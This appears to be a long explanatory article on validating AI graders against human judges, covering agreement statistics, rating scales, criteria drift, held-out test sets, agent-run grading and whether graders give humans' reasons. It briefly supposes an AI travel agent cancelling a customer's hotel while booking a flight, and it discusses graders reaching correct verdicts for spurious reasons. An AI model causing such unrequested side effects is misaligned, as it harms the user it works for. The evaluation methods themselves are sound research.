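To find out how much this matters, they tested commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. The existing human ratings were all forced choice, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values, based on how the models behaved, and worked out the human response sets each one implied. They then picked the best grader by various agreement measures and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was.

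Guerdan and colleagues report in the final version of their paper, which covers nine models, that standard forced-choice validation picked graders that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader on the toxicity task, but forced choice ranked it seventh. It ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, though Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's were. The human response sets are reconstructions, so these figures show how bad the selection can be but don't estimate how bad it usually is. On one task, a standard forced-choice measure did pick the best grader.

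When the rubric doesn't settle a case, the best remedy is to add the missing rule. The rubric's author can state that a log nobody reads counts as hiding failures, or add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it. Where no rule is possible, people can mark every verdict they find reasonable, though this takes more thought per case. A team that already has a large set of verdicts from people who had to choose just one doesn't need to start again. In one study, researchers collected both kinds of response on only 100 items and estimated the rest, and they selected graders almost as well as when they had every reasonable verdict for every item.

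### Choosing a scale

If the verdict is a score, its range matters too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so a coarse scale didn't force anyone to round. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. (The measure, the intraclass correlation, has a maximum of 1 and drops when one group scores consistently higher than the other.)

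This modestly supports 0–5 as a default. The best scale varied by task, and for answers to MT-Bench questions it was 0–10, with agreement of 0.570 compared with 0.517 on 0–5. Each task had only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Agreement varied much more by task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.582 for judging summaries.

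Scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the six graders, gave nearly consistent scores across the three scales when judging toxicity (0.972) but not when judging MT-Bench answers (0.479). A team that collects human scores out of 5 and grader scores out of 10 can't make them comparable just by halving the grader's scores. If the decision is whether to accept or reject, it is simpler to ask for that decision directly.

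### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want by grading, so the human's standard can change while the team is recording it. *Who Validates the Validators?* named this "criteria drift". The nine programmers in its study were building automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said.

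Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. An output they had failed early on might therefore have passed later, even though the written criterion hadn't changed.

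Adding a criterion usually means that the person has noticed something they cared about all along. The proper-noun change is more worrying because the standard moved towards what the model was already doing. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* had experts and lay users set criteria before and after seeing outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, possibly because concrete examples narrowed people's attention, and the paper raises the same doubt about how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to those particular outputs. One way to find out is to show people work from a different agent and see whether they still want the new criterion.

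The criteria may keep changing even with more grading time. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares this to a court, where new cases keep testing the meaning of old rules. But a team can keep its reference verdicts consistent. It can begin with a practice round, and one participant suggested looking at no fewer than 20 examples before choosing criteria. The team then writes down the criteria and dates them. If a criterion changes later, someone regrades the earlier cases it affects. Repeating a few early cases near the end, as the demographic-framing study did with its hidden repeats, will reveal changes that nobody noticed.

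### Keeping cases for a final test

Before anyone adjusts the grader, the team should set aside part of the reference for a final test. The team can use the remaining cases to try out prompts and rubrics, but the score on those cases will overstate how well the grader matches the engineer. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a rubric on 50 cases, and every version would match the engineer 80% of the time in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 90% by luck. Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the team needs fresh cases to measure it.

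The practice cases can't serve as the final test, since people fitted the criteria to them. Closely related cases should also stay together, either all in the practice set or all in the test set. If five patches fix the same blank-line bug and the team used three of them to write the rubric, the other two are hardly new test cases.

A locked set can also go out of date. A team that switches to a different agent needs new cases. If the criteria change, the locked verdicts still reflect the old standard, so people need to judge the locked cases again under the new criteria, still without seeing the grader's answers. Chehbouni and colleagues ask teams to state whether they changed the criteria after tuning the grader and why they stopped.

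## Measuring agreement on verdicts

With a set of human verdicts locked away, the team can run the grader on the same cases and count how often the two agree. In this invented example, an engineer and a grader have each accepted or rejected the same 200 patches:

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 150 | 20 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 20 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which the grader and the engineer give the same verdict, here (150 + 20) / 200 = 85%. This is only five percentage points above what a grader would score by accepting every patch, since the engineer accepted 160 of the 200.

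The 85% agreement rate also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the grader makes. The engineer rejected 40 patches, and the grader rejected only 20 of those. Another grader could reject 30 of the 40, also reject 20 patches that the engineer accepted, and still agree with the engineer 85% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with P_e, the agreement two evaluators would reach if each kept the same acceptance rate but gave out verdicts at random:

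κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The engineer accepts 80% of the patches and the grader accepts 85%. By chance, both would accept 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% and both would reject 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so P_e is 71%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, kappa is 0.

Kappa treats the two evaluators alike, so it can't show which is stricter. If the table's two disagreement counts, 10 and 20, were swapped, kappa would still be 0.48, but the grader would catch 20 of the engineer's 30 rejections instead of 20 of 40.

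Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. Suppose the grader keeps the same error rates, catching half of the bad patches and wrongly rejecting 1 good patch in 16, but the engineer now rejects only 5% of patches. Agreement rises from 85% to about 92%, while kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.33. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from sets with different rejection rates, or to rely on the usual labels of "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80.

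The simplest protection is to publish the four counts next to kappa. Readers can then see that the grader misses half of the bad patches and how uncertain that figure is. With only 40 rejected patches, a 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from about 35% to 65%. Halving that range takes about 160 rejected patches, which would require a random sample of about 800 patches.

The counts also let a team correct the pass rate it reports:

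corrected pass rate = (grader's pass rate − share of bad patches it accepts) / (share of good patches it accepts − share of bad patches it accepts)

The grader in the table accepts 50% of bad patches and 93.75% of good ones. If it accepts 72% of next month's patches, the engineer would probably accept only about 50% of them, since (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.9375 − 0.50) ≈ 0.50. This estimate holds only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and they may shift if the agent changes.

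### Correlation ignores strictness

When the verdicts are scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the grader's scores rise and fall with the human's. If an engineer gives four patches 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the grader gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the two never give the same score. With a pass mark of 4, the engineer passes two patches and the grader passes one. (For scores, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses but still penalises a grader that is always one point too harsh.)

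*Judge's Verdict* shows that a grader's scores can correlate well with those of experts and still fail a test of agreement. Three experts and 54 graders compared 1,994 answers with a correct answer and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The scores of 36 graders had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa, which required them to come close to the experts' agreement with each other or exceed it. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.818 but failed the kappa test, with a kappa of 0.728 compared with an average of 0.801 between pairs of experts. The passing threshold is rough because the study based it on the spread among only three pairs of experts.

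Correlation looks even better when it is calculated on averages. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 chatbots flatter users, pose as human or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. Three graders checked the same replies, and their rankings of the chatbots correlated at 0.96 or more. On individual replies, kappa between pairs of graders was only 0.49 to 0.72. As a grader, Claude Opus 4.6 marked Claude Opus 5.5 as breaking the rules in 28.5% of checks, while GPT-5.4 did so in 41.2%.

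A company that only wants to know which chatbot behaves best would get nearly the same answer from any of the three graders. But if a regulator allowed violations in at most 30% of checks, whether Claude Opus 5.5 passed would depend on the grader.

### People's agreement with each other as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.48 between a grader and a human is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same task. If two engineers reach only 0.50 with each other, the grader agrees with them nearly as well as a colleague would. If they reach 0.90, the grader is missing something that both engineers can see.

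*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, shows why a grader's agreement with humans should be compared with the humans' agreement with each other separately for each criterion. The grader agreed with two doctors more than they agreed with each other on accuracy, but less on completeness. On accuracy, the grader's kappa was 0.788 with a senior ophthalmologist and 0.745 with a resident, while the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.664. On completeness, the grader's kappas were 0.436 and 0.471, and the doctors' was 0.572.

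Huang and colleagues made the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, their main grader. Six people labeled 90 replies, with two people labeling each one. The grader agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.76.

A second study, with 180 new replies, gave a similar overall result. Kappa was 0.65 between the grader and people, and 0.73 between people. The study also had enough replies to examine each rule separately. On flattery, kappa was 0.44 between the grader and people, and 0.76 between people. On whether a chatbot was imitating human speech, the grader agreed with people more than they agreed with each other (0.65 against 0.47). Each rule had only 20 replies, so these figures are imprecise, but the flattery gap is too large to ignore. The grader also had an advantage, because the researchers had revised the rubric until Claude's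 verdicts matched their own reading of the rules.

A grader's agreement with individual people should be compared with those people's agreement with each other. An average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier for a grader to match. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, graders' scores on task quality had a correlation of 0.418 with individual people's scores and 0.519 with the average of three people's scores. Individual people's scores correlated with each other at 0.474, so the graders agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would misleadingly suggest that the graders did better than a person.

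A grader can agree with a human evaluator more often than two humans agree with each other. Suppose two engineers each misjudge 1 patch in 10, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of patches, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A grader that never made a mistake would agree with each of them 90% of the time. If a grader agrees with them only 82% of the time, it may be making as many mistakes as they do.

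Agreement above the human level is harder to interpret. Four graders in *Judge's Verdict* agreed with the experts unusually well compared with how well the experts agreed with one another. The results don't show whether these graders were more reliable than a single expert or followed the majority view and missed subtleties that divided the experts.

Where only one person's standard counts, the yardstick is how often that person gives the same verdict on repeated cases.

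### A test for replacing a person

Comparing two kappas still leaves someone to decide whether 0.71 is close enough to 0.76. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It works as follows:

1. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 cases, and the grader judges them too.
2. The team leaves one person out. On each case, it checks how well the grader agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person left out agrees with them.
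3. It works out the share of cases on which the grader did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both shares.
4. It subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because human verdicts cost more. The grader beats the person if its own share is higher than the reduced one by a statistically significant margin.
5. It repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of people the grader beats, and the grader passes if this is at least 0.5.

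Suppose three engineers judge 100 patches and the team leaves out the first. The grader agrees with the other two better than the first engineer does on 8 patches, worse on 6 and equally well on 86. The grader therefore does at least as well as the engineer on 94% of patches, and the engineer does at least as well as the grader on 92%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the grader has to exceed only 82%, and it does so comfortably. Without the allowance, a two-point lead on 100 patches would be far too small to be statistically significant, so the result depends on the choice of allowance.

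A large allowance can let a useless grader pass. Suppose 20% of patches deserve rejection and each of the three engineers gets 90% of verdicts right. A grader that accepts everything will lose to an engineer on about 15% of patches, mostly bad ones, and win on about 7%, mostly good ones that the engineer wrongly rejected. With an allowance of 20 points, it would usually pass a test of 100 patches. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for cases where one verdict is much more common than the other.

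In a trial of the standard test with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on each of nine datasets. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. The test also requires the same people to judge every case, which is often impractical because crowd workers come and go, and an expert who needs an hour per case won't judge a hundred cases.

### Testing without shared annotators

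*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version that needs at least three human verdicts per case but doesn't require the same people throughout. This version draws a random sample of the cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human verdicts for each. It then replaces one of the three with the grader's verdict and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement changes across the whole sample. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the result depends on the particular cases and verdicts drawn.

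The grader passes if the test can rule out, at the usual 5% level, that adding it increases disagreement by more than a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, for instance, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may drop by at most 0.04. A grader that accepts everything no longer passes. In the example with three engineers, adding such a grader would cut agreement from about 0.53 to 0.19.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as graders on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, the graders passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset (35%). Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing raised the total to 95 (47%), but this somewhat overstates the graders' performance because the methods were chosen and scored on the same cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

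Whether a grader passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every grader passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness set (0.90), and adding even the best grader lowered agreement to 0.61 with the standard prompt. About 100 cases were often enough to reach a decision.

One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing was related to accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

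The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree with each other, because the loss it permits grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a grader that answered at random passed only when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In most of their datasets of human preferences between generated outputs, agreement is lower than that, so passing the test on them is weak evidence that a grader is good.

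A model grader can pass overall and still fail for some groups of annotators. On a conversation-safety dataset, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators' verdicts. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the grader shares with people, such as missing bugs near the end of long patches. Any problem with the human verdicts also affects the results of both tests, such as a form that made people choose one answer when several were reasonable.

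### When graders agree with each other

Agreement among several graders is not a reliable substitute for human verdicts, because the graders may share an error. Many models learn from similar text and go through similar training, so five graders may all reject the payment patch for its missing comments.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared scores from five model graders and three people for answers in eight Indian languages. The graders' scores for whether the language was acceptable correlated with each other at 0.356, nearly the same as the people's did (0.357), but correlated with the people's scores at only 0.207. The correlations for whether the answer contained invented facts were 0.349 among graders, 0.364 among people and 0.239 between graders and people. Someone who saw only the agreement among graders would have concluded that they were as good as people.

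The 58% and 66% mentioned earlier come from these correlations. The study tested only five of its 42 graders on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, about community health, a larger group of graders chose the better of two answers. Kappa was 0.445 between graders and 0.128 between graders and people.

Combining graders helped. For acceptable language, a single grader's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25, and averaging all five graders raised it to about 0.38. A third person reached about 0.43. The gains shrank with each added grader, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar graders would not quite match that person, because averaging removes the graders' separate errors but leaves the ones they share. On task quality, where a rater can check the answer against definite requirements, averaging two graders was enough to exceed a single person's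 correlation.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the legal study described earlier, seems to offer an even stronger warning. Its model graders agreed with each other far more than its three law students did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09), but only weakly with the students' average. The study concludes that the graders follow their own pattern rather than human judgment.

But a human alpha of 0.09 leaves little for a grader to match, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how little. If α is the agreement between single raters, a perfect grader's correlation with the average of three raters would be about

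√(3α / (1 + 2α)).

For α = 0.09, this is 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that, which is respectable, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. All of these numbers are uncertain because there are only 22 distinct cases. Low correlations with such a noisy average are weak evidence that the graders share a bias, though they may well share one.

The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the scores were close to the top of a five-point scale, so they would often have been this close by chance. Chance agreement was also high when the students recorded whether each required step of legal reasoning was present. They gave the same answer 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because the steps were almost always there. The graders matched the students on 96% to 98% of these answers, but a grader that always answered "yes"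 would have done almost as well.

The only clear human judgment left for the graders to match was the ranking of the three prompts used to produce the legal reasoning. All three students ranked the prompts in the same order, and so did all three graders. This gives some support for using graders to choose between prompts, but the study can't show whether they score a single piece of reasoning correctly. To test that, the researchers would need cases that vary more in quality, or a rubric that separates a 4 from a 5 more clearly.

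### What an overall figure hides

The grader in the table of 200 patches caught half of the 40 that the engineer rejected. Suppose 20 of those 40 patches crash and the other 20 hide failures, and the grader caught 18 that crash but only 2 that hide failures. The overall rate of one half would then be wrong for both groups, and the grader would be almost useless for catching patches that hide failures, the fault that matters most to the engineer.

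Something similar happened in a study of medical advice in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions from community health workers, with answers from language models and local clinicians. Five graders and six other clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that the recruiters looked for raters who were senior doctors with at least three years of experience.

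Across all the criteria, Claude 4.1 Opus was about as strict as the clinicians, though the estimate was too uncertain to count as a match. It matched them on only 4 of the 11 individual criteria. It was a little too lenient on some of the others and a little too harsh on the rest, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

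The graders did worst on demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. A weighted combination of three graders matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, but it couldn't help with bias because none of the graders had detected any.

Even the four matches are weaker evidence of agreement than they sound. A grader matched the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. It could do so even if it scored good answers too low and bad answers too high. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.53 between graders, 0.32 between clinicians and only 0.22 between a grader and a clinician.

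The graders worked from a simple prompt without Rwandan clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think a more detailed prompt might narrow the gap. The type of question probably matters too. They contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria. There, doctors wrote specific requirements for each case, such as naming the right drug and dose, and the grader only had to decide whether the answer met them. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

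The Rwandan clinicians cost about $9 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive grader. It would be sensible to use the grader for the criteria on which it agrees with clinicians case by case, and to keep paying people to look for bias.

### Verdicts on whole agent runs

All of these studies graded fairly short outputs. An agent that works for an hour leaves a long record, and it can succeed at the task while also doing something nobody wanted. For example, an AI travel agent might book the right flight but also cancel the customer's hotel.

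In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed more than 1,300 runs by agents using websites. For each run, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects and whether it repeated actions unnecessarily. A team that validates its grader only on success won't learn how well the grader detects side effects, such as a cancelled hotel booking.

The researchers compared 12 graders with the experts and found that giving a grader a simpler version of the run could produce better agreement than earlier methods. Agreement can therefore depend on how the run is presented as well as on which model grades it, so a team that changes the presentation needs to validate the grader again.

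They also checked the fixed rules that many agent benchmarks use to decide whether a run succeeded. These rules rejected many runs that the experts considered valid, which made some agents look less capable than they were. A grader that disagrees with such a rule may be right, so agreement with a benchmark's pass marks is a poor substitute for agreement with people. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends the comparison with human verdicts to phone agents, testing four published grading methods and a simple new prompt with newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

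When tasks are harder, agents fail more often, so a larger share of the runs a grader accepts will be failures. In the table of 200 patches, the grader accepted 170, of which only 20 (12%) were bad. If a team used the same grader, with the same error rates, on long tasks where the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, then out of 1,000 runs the grader would accept about 281 of the 300 successes and 350 of the 700 failures. More than half of the accepted runs would be failures, and training the agent on them would reward failure more often than success.

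## Comparing the grader's reasons with the human's

In the payment-patch case, the grader and the engineer gave the same verdict for unrelated reasons. Finding such mismatches across hundreds of cases requires a procedure, because people and models word the same reason differently and often give several reasons without separating them.

### Counting the reasons a grader recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a procedure called MetaJudge. They built it on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two responses to a prompt and explain their preference in their own words. It works as follows:

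1. GPT-5 splits the human explanations for each case into single reasons. It keeps specific complaints, merges duplicates and drops vague remarks such as "the response is perfectly helpful".
2. The grader reads the same two responses and lists its own reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict. Every grader has to give the same number of reasons, for example five, so that a long list brings no advantage.
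3. Another model, the matcher, finds the grader's closest reason for each human reason and scores the match from 0 to 1. The same point with the same evidence earns 1. A complaint that something is illogical, without saying where, earns 0.
4. Each of the grader's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several.

The result for one case is

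rationale consistency = total of the match scores / number of human reasons,

and a grader's overall figure is the average across cases.

The matcher can give partial credit. In one case, readers objected that a story was confusing because a dragon and another character were both named Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the story had "a Hinata dragon", and the matcher gave this 0.25. The model missed the other two human reasons, so its score for the case was 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08.

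For the payment patch, suppose the engineer gives four reasons: damaged payments disappear without a report, the handler also hides errors unrelated to parsing, the log no longer gives the line number, and no test includes a damaged record. The grader gives five: the code has no comments, the handler catches every kind of error, not just parsing errors, no test covers a damaged record, the function is too long, and the error handling "could be better". Two of these match the engineer's reasons, and the last is too vague to count, so rationale consistency is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

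The grader's three useless reasons don't lower its score, because the measure counts only how many of the human's reasons the grader recovered. The measure also gives every human reason the same weight, so this grader scores 0.5 even though it missed the vanishing payments, while a grader that mentioned only the vanishing payments would score 0.25. If the engineer has marked which reasons would justify rejection on their own, the team can also report how often the grader finds those.

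### The same verdict for different reasons

In another case, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human evaluators preferred response B. They criticized response A for leaving out the product's name, using hashtags that don't belong in advertisements, and going over 100 characters, and they criticized B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance.

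Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, missing only the hashtags, and scored 0.75. o3-mini gave none and scored 0. Its reasons were that B used emoji, labelled its options clearly and had a heading describing the advertisements as under 100 characters. The heading was accurate, but o3-mini's reason would have applied even if the advertisements had been too long.

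Wang and colleagues ran the procedure on 19 models and 1,000 cases, divided equally between general conversation, code, science and maths, and languages other than English. o3 and o3-mini picked the response that people preferred about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on reasons. This matters when choosing a grader because small, cheap models are the obvious choice for grading thousands of outputs, and comparing only verdicts would make them look about as good as the larger ones.

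Even the best models scored only about 0.4, but the test makes a high score difficult, so this doesn't necessarily mean they share fewer than half of people's reasons. The matcher is instructed to prefer low scores. Some cases have six or seven human reasons, which a list of five can't fully cover. Most importantly, each list of human reasons combines the comments of several people.

In one case, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized him, and one response suggested that Geoffrey Howe might have called himself "mesmerized" by her. Three evaluators' comments produced a list of three complaints: nothing supports the quotation, the response never plainly denies the hypnosis claim, and it digresses into a discussion of metaphor. One evaluator had mentioned only the unsupported quotation, so that person would score 0.33 against a list that includes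 their own comment.

So 0.4 may be close to what a single person would get, or well below it. Comparing the graders with a single person would settle this, but Wang and colleagues compare them only with the combined list and with each other.

### Missing the reason that mattered

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a grader that picks the right response also gives the decisive reason for preferring it. In the paper's example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The better response offers comfort, and the worse one explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. A grader picks the better response, but because it uses bullet points rather than because it offers comfort.

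Their matcher reads a reference rationale, picks out the decisive reasons and answers yes or no to whether the grader's rationale identifies them. A vague statement that one response is "more detailed" counts as a no. The main measure is

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reasons / all correct verdicts.

(Wang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later.)

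These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

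The graders' verdict accuracy differed by less than six percentage points, but their spurious correctness ranged from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for grading, was slightly more accurate than the general-purpose Qwen3-14B but much worse at giving the right reasons.

Thinking at length before answering doesn't always improve a grader's reasons, although Lai and colleagues conclude that it does. With thinking turned on, GPT-5's spurious correctness fell from 20.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 24.9% to 29.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also got worse on the other two benchmarks in the study.

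GPT-5 gives the decisive reason for 88% of its correct verdicts here, but no model got far above 0.4 in MetaJudge, although both studies use HelpSteer3. The studies measure different things, and the two measures can even rank graders in opposite orders. For the payment patch, the grader that scored 0.5 on rationale consistency would count as spuriously correct because it missed the vanishing payments, while the grader that scored 0.25 would not. Spurious correctness is the more useful measure for a team that mainly wants to trust the verdicts. If an agent will use the rationale as a list of things to fix, the reasons the grader leaves out matter too.

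A grader can also consider the same criterion as the human and reach the wrong conclusion about it. It might discuss the error handling in the payment patch, as the engineer did, but call it robust when the engineer did not. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a grader covers the human's criteria and whether it reaches the human's conclusions on those it covers. Training a grader only on verdicts could lower both measures even as its verdicts improved.

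None of these measures shows whether a stated reason produced the verdict, which takes experiments on the grader itself.

### Gemini 3 Pro as author, matcher and grader

Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% is hard to interpret because the model also wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each grader's rationale matched them. When it was the grader, it compared its own rationale with a reference it had also written, and might have treated its own way of setting out an argument as the right one.

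For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the comments of three human evaluators into one reference rationale, with instructions to give objective errors priority over matters of taste when the evaluators disagreed. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which response won, so Gemini 3 Pro was told the winner and had to explain the choice. The reference reasons for those two benchmarks are therefore its guesses about why people chose as they did.

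Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness was lowest on those two benchmarks, at 1.7% and 1.6%. On PPE-Preference, it picked the right response only 62.7% of the time, less often than most of the other graders, yet almost every correct verdict came with the approved reason. Most graders also did better there than on HelpSteer3, so this doesn't prove favouritism. Neither benchmark contains human reasons, so we can't tell from these figures how well Gemini 3 Pro's reasons match people's.

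Lai and colleagues had human annotators judge 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales from HelpSteer3 to check the matcher, Gemini 3 Pro. The matcher's decisions agreed with the annotators' with an F1 of 0.904. A matcher that accepted every rationale could have scored about 0.75 if 60% of them were good, so this is a modest success. The check covered only Qwen's rationales, so it couldn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is more lenient toward its own.

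The gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is more trustworthy because neither is a Gemini model. MetaJudge has a milder version of the same problem, since GPT-5 split the human comments into lists of points and was also one of the best graders. It was instructed not to add points the humans hadn't made, and Wang and colleagues checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful. A team running its own comparison can avoid the problem by using a matcher from a different developer than the graders and having the human evaluators split up their own reasons.

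### How much people's own reasons differ

The moral-judgment study by Machidon and colleagues includes the human comparison that MetaJudge lacks. It also needs no matcher, because people and models chose their reasons from the same fixed lists. Three people judged each of 500 short cases, deciding, for example, whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. In everyday cases, anyone who judged an action wrong then chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

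Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of cases. To compare principles, the researchers divided the number that both sides chose by the number that either side chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. For questions with a single best reason, the researchers measured how often both sides picked the same one.

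| | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in cases about fairness | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Most of the gap between models' reasons and people's reflects ordinary variation among people. In everyday cases, the overlap between people and models is 0.650 short of perfect, while the overlap between people is 0.580 short. Replacing the model with another person would remove only about a tenth of the shortfall, or about a fifth for the two questions with a single best reason. The figures for people and models pool several models, so the best models may overlap more with people.

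The average overlap between the models' reasons and people's can hide a consistent difference. People's choices vary from one person to the next, while the models tend to differ from them in the same direction. When assessing an excuse for not doing a duty, people most often chose "irrelevant" as their reason (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

In one case, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Several models also chose "morally wrong" for a person who wouldn't walk the dog because they had walked it yesterday.

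These reasons could lead to different verdicts on a new case. The excuse "No, because I washed this car" is just as irrelevant to the toll but involves no wrongdoing. Someone who rejects irrelevant excuses would reject it, while a grader that looks for immoral conduct might accept it. The study didn't test such variations, and the models might get them right.

The leading models overlap with one another (0.687) much more than they do with people, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for human reasons, as it is for human verdicts. The human figures have limits too, since they come from five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds who judged cases the researchers chose because they required moral thought.

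Even one person's reasons can change while the verdict stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge whether statements followed from a text, and then whether the same statements followed from a picture. Out of 850 pairs of explanations, annotators kept both label and reason in 234, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. The study chose these statements because the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and picture, so reasons probably change less often in ordinary repeat grading. But an engineer who sees only the code may reject the payment patch for a different reason than one who sees the job's output, so the grader and the human should see the same material.

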